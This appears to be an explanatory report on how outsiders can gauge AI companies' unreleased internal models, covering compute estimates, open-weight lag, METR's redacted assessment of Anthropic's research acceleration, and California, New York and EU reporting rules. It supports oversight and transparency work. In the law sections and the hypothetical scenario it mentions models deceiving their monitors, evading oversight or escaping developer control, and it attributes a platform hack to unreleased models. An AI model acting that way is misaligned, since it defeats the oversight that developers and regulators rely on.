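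A group of sources that large can establish that stronger models exist and that staff disagree about what to do with them. The companies' replies support this. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. In the replies Mills printed, neither company disputes that the unreleased models are more powerful.

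The number of sources is less helpful for judging how much more powerful the models are. Twenty-five colleagues may all be repeating the same internal presentation. Worried employees are also probably more likely to talk to a journalist than contented ones. Readers can't tell how many sources had used the models. The leaked Amazon records that Reveal obtained included weekly injury figures for individual warehouses, which others could later compare with official data. Mills's article contains no test scores that anyone could check in this way.

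Testimony has one advantage over company announcements, because people who use a model also see it fail. Mills wrote that internal models had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. This puts only a very loose upper bound on the models' abilities, but a company's list of successes could not have provided any upper bound. Leaked test results that included failures would give a much tighter one, though they still couldn't rule out that the model would have succeeded with better prompts or tools.

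Accidents can also reveal a capability that the company would have preferred to keep secret. Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models. Like the mathematical proofs, such an event sets a lower bound on what the models can do, but the developer did not select it as a showcase.

### Chips, buildings and accounts

Large AI models need buildings full of specialised chips, and these buildings are hard to hide. Analysts can use permits, satellite images and cooling equipment to estimate a site's electricity supply, and from that the number of chips it could run. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2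 in Tennessee.

An analyst has to make several further guesses to estimate a model's capability from a building. A hypothetical site with 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if every chip ran at full speed. If half the chips were serving customers and the rest ran at 40% of full speed, a 90-day training run would use only about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The larger figure is an upper bound on what the site can compute in that time, but a developer may also train a model across several sites or rent chips elsewhere.

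An estimate of the operations used in training doesn't set an upper bound on a model's capability, because developers keep getting more from the same number of operations by choosing better training data, changing the model's design and improving the later stages of training. A developer whose methods are about three times as efficient as its rivals' can get as much from 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations as the rivals get from 4.7 × 10²⁶. Companies guard these methods closely, and satellite images don't show them.

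Epoch's own table of models shows how badly the inference can fail:

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, used about 86 times as many operations as Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, but scored practically the same. Epoch labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap. Kimi's developers also had an extra six months to learn from other people's work. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the computing. Epoch gives no compute figure for the closed 2026 models in the table, so outsiders often cannot even begin the calculation.

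Computing capacity is a better indicator of scale of use, because a company that wants to replace most of its researchers with AI needs chips to run it on, however clever its methods are. Todd estimates that one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, so the imaginary site could run about a million of them, or far fewer if the model were much larger.

A chip maker's sales often show who owns the chips but not who uses them or for what, because AI companies rent much of their computing power from cloud providers. Rental prices may give an earlier hint. Todd argues that the rent for a chip should rise towards the value of the work that AI can do on it. Rents had been falling by about 30% a year, but in the spring of 2026 he found that they had risen by 30% in four months. A company with a very capable model that it kept to itself would have good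 reason to bid up rents, but so would a company with many paying customers. Todd thought the rise might be a temporary effect of Anthropic's popular coding products.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so it now has to publish accounts every quarter, as Tesla did after buying Grohmann. Investors can sue over false statements in these filings, which makes them more trustworthy than a blog post. Outsiders can learn from them how fast sales are growing and how much the company spends on research and computing. Todd calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first quarter of 2026, before the listing. But revenue comes from models that customers can use. A captive model appears only in the costs, and accounting rules don't require a company to separate the cost of running it from the cost of training the next one.

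If Anthropic's spending on computing rose much faster than its sales, outsiders could infer that it was training larger models or using more AI internally, but they could not tell which. Its accounts would help them limit their estimates of the scale of this work, but not of how capable the models were.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Outsiders can measure fairly well how far the best open-weight models trail the best public closed models, because anyone can download and test the open ones and pay to test the closed ones. Since January 2026, the lag has averaged four months on Epoch's index. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka used different scores and put the lag at about three months for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in the spring, it put its own lag at three to six months, according to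 Transformer.

The measured lag between closed and open-weight models starts from the date the closed model reached the public, so a secret capability may take longer to become available to everyone than the lag suggests. If the best open-weight model of December matches a closed model released in September, the measured lag is three months. If the developer had already been using that model internally since July, the real lag is five months. With an internal period as long as GPT-4's, which Delaney and colleagues put at roughly six months, it would be nine. Developers of open-weight models also have unreleased models, so the gap between the two groups' best internal models may be smaller, but the public can't use those models either.

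The visible gap between the leading companies and open-weight developers could close while the real gap grows. Suppose the leading companies release their last public model in January and open-weight developers match it in April. The measured lag is three months, and the best public models from both groups now have the same test scores, but the leading companies have had three more months to improve the models they kept private. Open-weight developers would probably also progress more slowly from then on, because they could no longer distill the newest closed models.

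## What outside evaluators found when companies let them in

Outsiders can measure how far open-weight models trail the best released ones, but they need a company's help to learn how far its unreleased models are ahead of both. In a high-access assessment, a company gives outside evaluators access to internal data, staff or unreleased models. In return, it often keeps a redaction right, which lets it remove non-public information from what they publish.

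The evaluator METR, which analysed OpenAI's pretraining record, has carried out several such studies. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its risk report with and without redactions, so METR could read the material that the public would not see.

### A pilot with four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR wider access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model or models and read their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem before answering. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving.

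METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies could not veto that report and saw a draft only a week before its planned publication. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

But any company could leave the pilot silently until it had approved information for the report. Readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left, and a company with embarrassing results would have had the best reason to leave.

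METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It also admits that its need to stay on good terms with the companies influenced which redactions it contested. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though competitors and economists would probably have found those comparisons the most useful part.

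### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, covers one company in much more depth. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators. The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on headcount and the use of AI. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used for each kind of training, and forecasts of how a future model would score.

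METR did not try the unreleased models this time. It neither requested nor received access to them, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR therefore learned about their capability from Anthropic's records and staff. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A well-specified task has clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. Deciding which experiment to run next is harder to grade, and METR had weaker evidence about such work. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

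### From test scores to a rate of progress

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because early models fail almost all of it and later ones pass almost all of it. Epoch's method combines many benchmarks by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assuming that they determine the model's score:

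expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Each benchmark has its own a, which sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a is 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should get 50% of the tasks right, a model at 155 should get 62%, and a model at 160 should get 73%. In practice the analyst knows only the scores, so a computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all of them. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still get comparable values of C if other models were tested on both of their benchmarks.

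METR then placed each model on a timeline. For an unreleased model, it used the date when most Anthropic employees could start using it. In the main analysis, index scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices in the analysis, such as its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. If a hypothetical company's best model rises from 140 to 155 on the index in one year and from 155 to 184 in the next, progress is 1.9 times as fast in the second year. But nobody can directly check that a point near the top of the index is worth the same as a point lower down. A different assumption about the hardest tasks might shrink every distance above 155 by two-fifths. The models would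 stay in the same order, but progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast in the second year.

Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone can't rule out a small acceleration. METR's overall estimate of about two also relied on evidence it could not publish.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR gives two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

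### What the unreleased models added

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a one-time jump in progress with Mythos followed by a return to the old rate. He considered that a valid reading of the public models alone, though he had always been sceptical of it.

Later models help distinguish a single jump from a faster rate, since the two can look the same for a while. If the old rate was 15 points a year, a single jump of 7 points would leave every later model 7 points above the old trend. A new rate of 29 points a year would also put models 7 points above the old trend after six months, but 14 points above it after a year. An outsider with one model from the sixth month can't tell which happened, but someone inside the company who can also see newer models has a good chance of telling.

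Including the unreleased models affected the choice between these explanations much more than it affected the estimated rate. According to Mowshowitz, an earlier Anthropic system card had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and the newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways, including one with only public models. dprkay thinks METR's evidence counts against a jump alone, but that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one would fit quite well.

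Another LessWrong commenter, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, doubts that anyone needed internal data to see the change. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that Anthropic's progress also speeds up in late 2025 on Epoch's ordinary index, which uses public models. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. Each company would then have sped up once, for a reason that has little to do with AI doing research.

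This explanation fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. It also fits METR's observation, reported by Brinsa, that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could exaggerate the later increase. It fits less well with METR's view that AI was causing most of the acceleration by October 2026. Readers can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that view.

Even specialists who followed the public evidence closely had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Within a week of METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts of when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50% chance of this happening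 before 2029. Now all of them expected it in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They may be wrong about the date, but their reaction is a fair measure of how much they could not infer from outside.

Outsiders had some warning from published figures. In July, Thomas Kwa argued in a post listed among METR's *Notes* that coding agents alone had more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers. He based this on standard economic assumptions and Anthropic's statement that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. But his estimate was only a lower bound on individual productivity, and outsiders could not infer from it how fast the models themselves were improving.

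### Why watching the chips would have missed it

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Analysts who estimate computing power from buildings and chip sales would have missed the acceleration even with perfect estimates, because they would have seen training compute growing no faster than before.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes progress as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", improved methods that get more from the same number of operations. If training compute is growing at its usual rate and the pace of progress has still doubled, the multipliers must be growing more than twice as fast as before. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic project or see the unredacted report.

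The size of the increase depends on s, the share of earlier progress that came from better methods. For the pace of progress to double without faster growth in compute, methods must improve (1 + s)/s times as fast as before. That is 2.5 times as fast if the share was two-thirds, as in Redwood Research's model of the Mythos survey, and 3 times as fast if it was half. Cotra gives the same range of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the total speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

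Like Redwood, Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. In that simple model, the speed of research rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling that speed takes four to nine times the labour. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research is faster. Allowing for this, Cotra suggests that AI may need to speed up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, though she calls the number very uncertain.

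Anthropic's staff had given a similar figure in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and staff may well have overestimated the benefit, as programmers in earlier research did. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling the rate of progress would take about a fortyfold gain in productivity. If AI really has caused most of a doubling, and the true gain is twelvefold or less, that estimate was much too high, and Redwood's figure of 5.3 looks more plausible.

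METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Lifland and colleagues combine the two estimates and conclude that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly 2 to the power 0.8. METR thought other factors had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The interviews did not settle what caused the speed-up. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed, so a leak from one well-placed employee could easily have misled outsiders.

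### The size of the internal-external gap

METR's chart also allows a rough estimate of how far Anthropic's best internal model was ahead of its best public one. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compared the two day by day from late February to late September 2026 and found an average gap of about 5 index points. The gap was 5.4 points after accounting for a period when Anthropic had withdrawn its Fable model, and 4.5 in another version of the calculation.

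An outsider needs the rate of progress to convert points into time. dprkay gives the slope of the recent trend in METR's chart as 29 points a year, so a gap of 5 points is 5/29 of a year, or about two months. Brinton's other figures also come to about two months. At the earlier rate of roughly 15 points a year, the same gap would have been about four months. The same capability gap therefore amounts to fewer months when progress is faster.

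The public must wait longer than two months for a comparable model that anyone can download. Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months on Epoch's index, so the best of them were perhaps six months behind Anthropic's best internal model. With the three-month lag that Raschka calculated for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the total is five months. Adding the lags is rough because it combines two versions of the index and treats Anthropic's public models as the best available.

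The gap also varies widely around its two-month average. When a company's internal models improve at 29 points a year, the gap grows by about 2.4 points a month until the company releases a model, then shrinks suddenly. By the summer of 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic had kept Mythos from the general public for more than four months. But two internal models on METR's chart have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same pretrained model.

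The true gap may be larger than Brinton's average, because METR's dates show when most employees could use a model, and a smaller team may have started earlier. The gap in points also doesn't measure how much the company uses its model.

### What Anthropic wrote in public and in private

METR has also been able to compare some of Anthropic's published self-assessments with the evidence behind them. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

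METR also objected more broadly that Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated research but had neglected the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate it well before then. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report also relied substantially on unpublished internal tests and monitoring, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold them.

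METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence. By then METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any important field. The lack of such reports was useful evidence only because Anthropic had released the model. If Anthropic had kept the model to itself, METR would have had to rely more on the survey it had criticised.

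Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 reported a considerable speed-up from AI, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) noted that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were too easy to measure further improvement. By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products.

METR also read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

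The public statement accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess, but readers could not tell whether that guess was 1.2 or 1.97. The difference matters because Anthropic has attached commitments to a doubling. Cotra explains that the company's own safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, define "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" by two conditions. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in the document it filed before selling shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that it already had.

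METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. That was several weeks before the public read that research was less than twice as fast.

### What readers must take on trust

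For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, say whether the missing material was important to the findings, and freely state its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and some of it was hard to describe without revealing it. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

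Cotra says the missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration, and Mowshowitz says it also includes the analysis of what might slow further progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) treats METR's failure to find any obvious bottleneck over the next year as an important result, but readers can't examine how METR looked for one.

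Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. This is a clear case of proprietary cost, because a detailed account of which methods had worked would save a rival many failed experiments. It would also speed up AI development at other companies, which worries safety researchers, so Anthropic has a safety reason for secrecy as well as a commercial one. Outsiders can't check whether each redaction was necessary for either purpose. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

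METR considered the redacted evidence when it settled on a figure of about two, so a reader who accepts that figure and then raises it because of the redactions counts the same evidence twice. Some readers have treated the redactions as evidence in their own right, and Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that its full case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, though METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

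The value of a trusted evaluator's verdict depends partly on how settled the field is. A financial auditor can publish a short opinion because accountants agree on what the accounts must contain and how to check them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that research on losing control of AI has no such settled methods, and that companies don't make standardised claims for an auditor to verify. Other researchers therefore need to see the evidence and argue about it. In the dispute over Anthropic's late adoption of reasoning training, for example, a commenter with no special access proposed an explanation that the hidden evidence might support or refute.

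METR's independence also has limits. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment but did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given METR access and free use. METR needs companies to invite it back, and in the earlier pilot it admitted that this had influenced its choices. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the company now plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, which could make it harder for the company to choose a lenient one.

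### What governments get to see

Government testers, unlike METR, can keep everything they learn confidential. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI testing institute access to major new models before and after public release. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models, including GPT-5.5. But when access depends on a planned release, testers may see a model only after months of internal use, and they may never see one the company keeps to itself. In September 2026 the US government asked to get access before the UK institute, which could make British testers wait longer.

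Governments can widen the gap between a developer's internal and public models if they restrict only releases. *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions US export controls that delayed Claude Fable and government restrictions on the release of GPT-5.6. Its author tentatively recommends against such delays unless the developer also slows its internal work, because staff can otherwise keep using and improving models that nobody outside can test.

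On 27 November a UK parliamentary committee wrote to ask for the full text of METR's assessment, including the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would legally oblige the company to produce the documents, whereas a request may achieve little, as Sanders's committee found with Amazon. Legislators would also need people who could interpret the full text, because METR's researchers could not agree on a single reading even with eleven weeks and Anthropic's staff to consult.

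## What current laws require companies to report about internal AI use

METR saw Anthropic's internal records because Anthropic agreed to show them, but a law can require reports from an unwilling company, as OSHA's rules did with injuries at Amazon. Three laws now cover AI models that a company uses internally: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and the AI Act in the European Union. All three mainly address very serious harm, so companies must mostly report how dangerous an internal model might be. Only the European rules provide for a detailed account of what a model can do, and it is unclear whether they require one for a model that stays in-house.

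### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the text, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model, or started to, and that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates. Most of the duties about internal use apply only to these large developers.

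By Epoch's estimates, this threshold covers Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, which scored about as well. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that a fixed threshold will miss efficient new models while covering older, inefficient ones. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the security of unreleased models and the risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments when it deploys a model. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only its developer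 uses does not need a transparency report.

For internal use of its frontier models, the company instead sends California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) confidential summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". It sends them every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the OES in writing.

Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. If a model doubles the pace of its developer's research, the developer needs to mention this in the summaries only if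 its own assessment connects the speedup to one of those outcomes.

Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the OES within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most types of incident count only if they caused actual harm. Either someone died or was injured because a person stole or tampered with a model's weights or the developer lost control of the model, or a catastrophic risk materialised. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get round its controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

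The law's whistleblower protections cover employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), by the law firm Skadden, explains that a company may not retaliate when these employees report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or a violation of the law itself. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on their reports. A researcher who uses an unreleased model every day but has no safety duties may fall outside this protection. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

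After one year, the OES should have up to four confidential summaries from each large developer, and short reports on any critical safety incidents. An incident report gives the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Officials can also read the company's published framework and its transparency reports on released models. SB 53 does not require the summaries to name unreleased models, give their test scores, or state when staff began using them, so an official who had read everything a company filed might still not know how many unreleased models it had.

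The public sees even less, because the summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the OES must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, but the report need not cover the summaries. The state may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the provision allowing this does not list the summaries.

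A company may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The prohibition makes a summary more trustworthy than an ordinary announcement.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it was too broad and too vague, and the legislature agreed to amend it. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and that they bring the act into line with SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not yet require any company to report to New York.

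The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of SB 53's definitions and duties, including the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. Companies will send these summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also keeps them confidential. A company that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to inform the OES. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Kwon and Casper point out that the act has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protection.

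New York will also keep a register of large developers. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and renew it at least every two years. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but does not have to list its models. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

The office's power to make further rules may matter more. It can consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency, so even without a new law it could probably ask for the dates and test results that the summaries may omit. Its annual report, due from January 2028, may also include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so the office could publish aggregate information about internal use, which California's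 annual report does not have to include.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. The model rules took effect in August 2025. Kwon and Casper explain that the Act could apply to internal use because it covers systems that a company has "put into service", which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's "own use". An AI research assistant that a developer builds for its staff in the EU would seem to be covered.

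The Act's rules for models apply when a company places a model "on the market". Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model should also count as placed on the market if the company that developed it builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Developers usually connect a model to tools and company data before staff can do much with it, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models in internal use.

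Recital 97 also makes an exception for a model that a company develops and uses purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so the leading developers could hardly rely on this exception.

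Companies might instead rely on the research exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes systems developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. Kwon and Casper, who draw on the earlier paper *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, think that Article 2(6) protects systems such as models built for safety experiments, but should not cover the use of AI to speed up work on commercial models. Article 2(8) would stop applying once staff used the system for real work. These readings are sensible, but nobody has tested them. A company could argue that a model which only proposes and analyses experiments does only scientific research.

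The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it will meet their obligations for general-purpose models. Signatories with systemic-risk models commit to assessing risk "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes the period before release. They give the European Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Framework, which describes their processes at a high level, and a more detailed Model Report, which includes test results and describes the model's capabilities. They must update the report when those capabilities change materially. They must also report serious incidents at any stage, including serious cybersecurity breaches. The Code calls for public summaries of both documents only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

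Of the documents these laws require, the Model Report comes closest to the internal evidence METR saw at Anthropic. Kwon and Casper think regulators would not get one for a purely internal model, because the Code requires it only when a company places a model on the market. But they also use Recital 97 to argue that the Act covers internal models by treating them as placed on the market. If that reasoning is right, a regulator could argue that the company must provide a Model Report for an internal model too.

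### A model used for six months and never released

Suppose a company finishes training a model at the end of January 2027, when all three laws will be in force. The company has signed the EU's Code and is large enough to be covered by the American laws, and the model is above every threshold. For six months, researchers in San Francisco, New York and Dublin use the model to write code, run experiments and help design its successor. It harms nobody, and in August the company replaces it without having released it.

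| Law | Why it applies | What the regulator receives | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A large developer uses the model internally | About two summaries of risk assessments | The company's general framework |
| RAISE Act | The same, and part of the work is in New York | About two summaries, and the company's disclosure statement | The framework, and the company's name on a list |
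| EU AI Act and Code | Staff in the EU use a system built on the model | The company's framework, and perhaps a Model Report | At most, summaries of those documents |

Small changes to the story would change what the company has to report and when. If it had told the OES that it would report once a year, its only summary might arrive after it had stopped using the model. If nobody developed or ran the model in New York, that state's law would not apply. If the Dublin staff never used the model, the EU would probably not be entitled to a report on it.

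Suppose that in March the model deceives the staff who monitor it, in a way that meets the American definition of a critical safety incident. The company would have to report the incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. The public might first hear of it in California's next annual report, which would not name the company or the model. If nothing goes wrong, the public will probably never learn from the American filings that the model existed.

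### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in these laws. It is often unclear which internal uses the laws cover, systems are assessed at fixed points although they keep changing, and regulators cannot ask about a system they do not know exists. The legal texts support most of this, although some gaps are narrower or wider than the paper suggests.

Kwon and Casper's main complaint about the scope of the American laws is the word "extensively". A company's framework must describe how it reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally", but neither law defines this. It could depend on the number of users, the length of time or how much the company relies on the results. But the word does not appear in the duty to send summaries, which applies to any assessment of risk from internal use. The company has more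 freedom in deciding when to make an assessment, since it writes the framework that governs this.

The revenue threshold may leave a bigger gap. A startup with billions of dollars from investors could train a very capable model and keep it to itself. With no sales and no high-revenue affiliate, it would fall below the $500 million threshold, so it would not have to produce a framework or any summaries, though it would still have to report critical safety incidents. The American requirements on internal use therefore apply mainly to companies that also sell something, and outsiders already know the most about those companies.

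Kwon and Casper understate the problem of internal models that keep changing. Staff can retrain an internal model every week and connect it to new tools, with no release date to prompt a fresh assessment. SB 53 requires companies to explain in their frameworks when a modified model has changed enough to need new disclosures. This doesn't help with a purely internal model, because those disclosures are the transparency reports that companies publish when they release a model. Kwon and Casper treat the requirement as a partial remedy that leaves too much to the company.

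That leaves only the summaries, and a lot can change between one and the next. At the recent rate on METR's chart, Anthropic's best internal model gains about 7 index points in three months, which is more than its average lead over the company's best public model. The EU's Code handles this better because it calls for a new assessment after events such as a model getting more tools or computing power. But the company decides whether a change is material, and a long series of small changes might never qualify.

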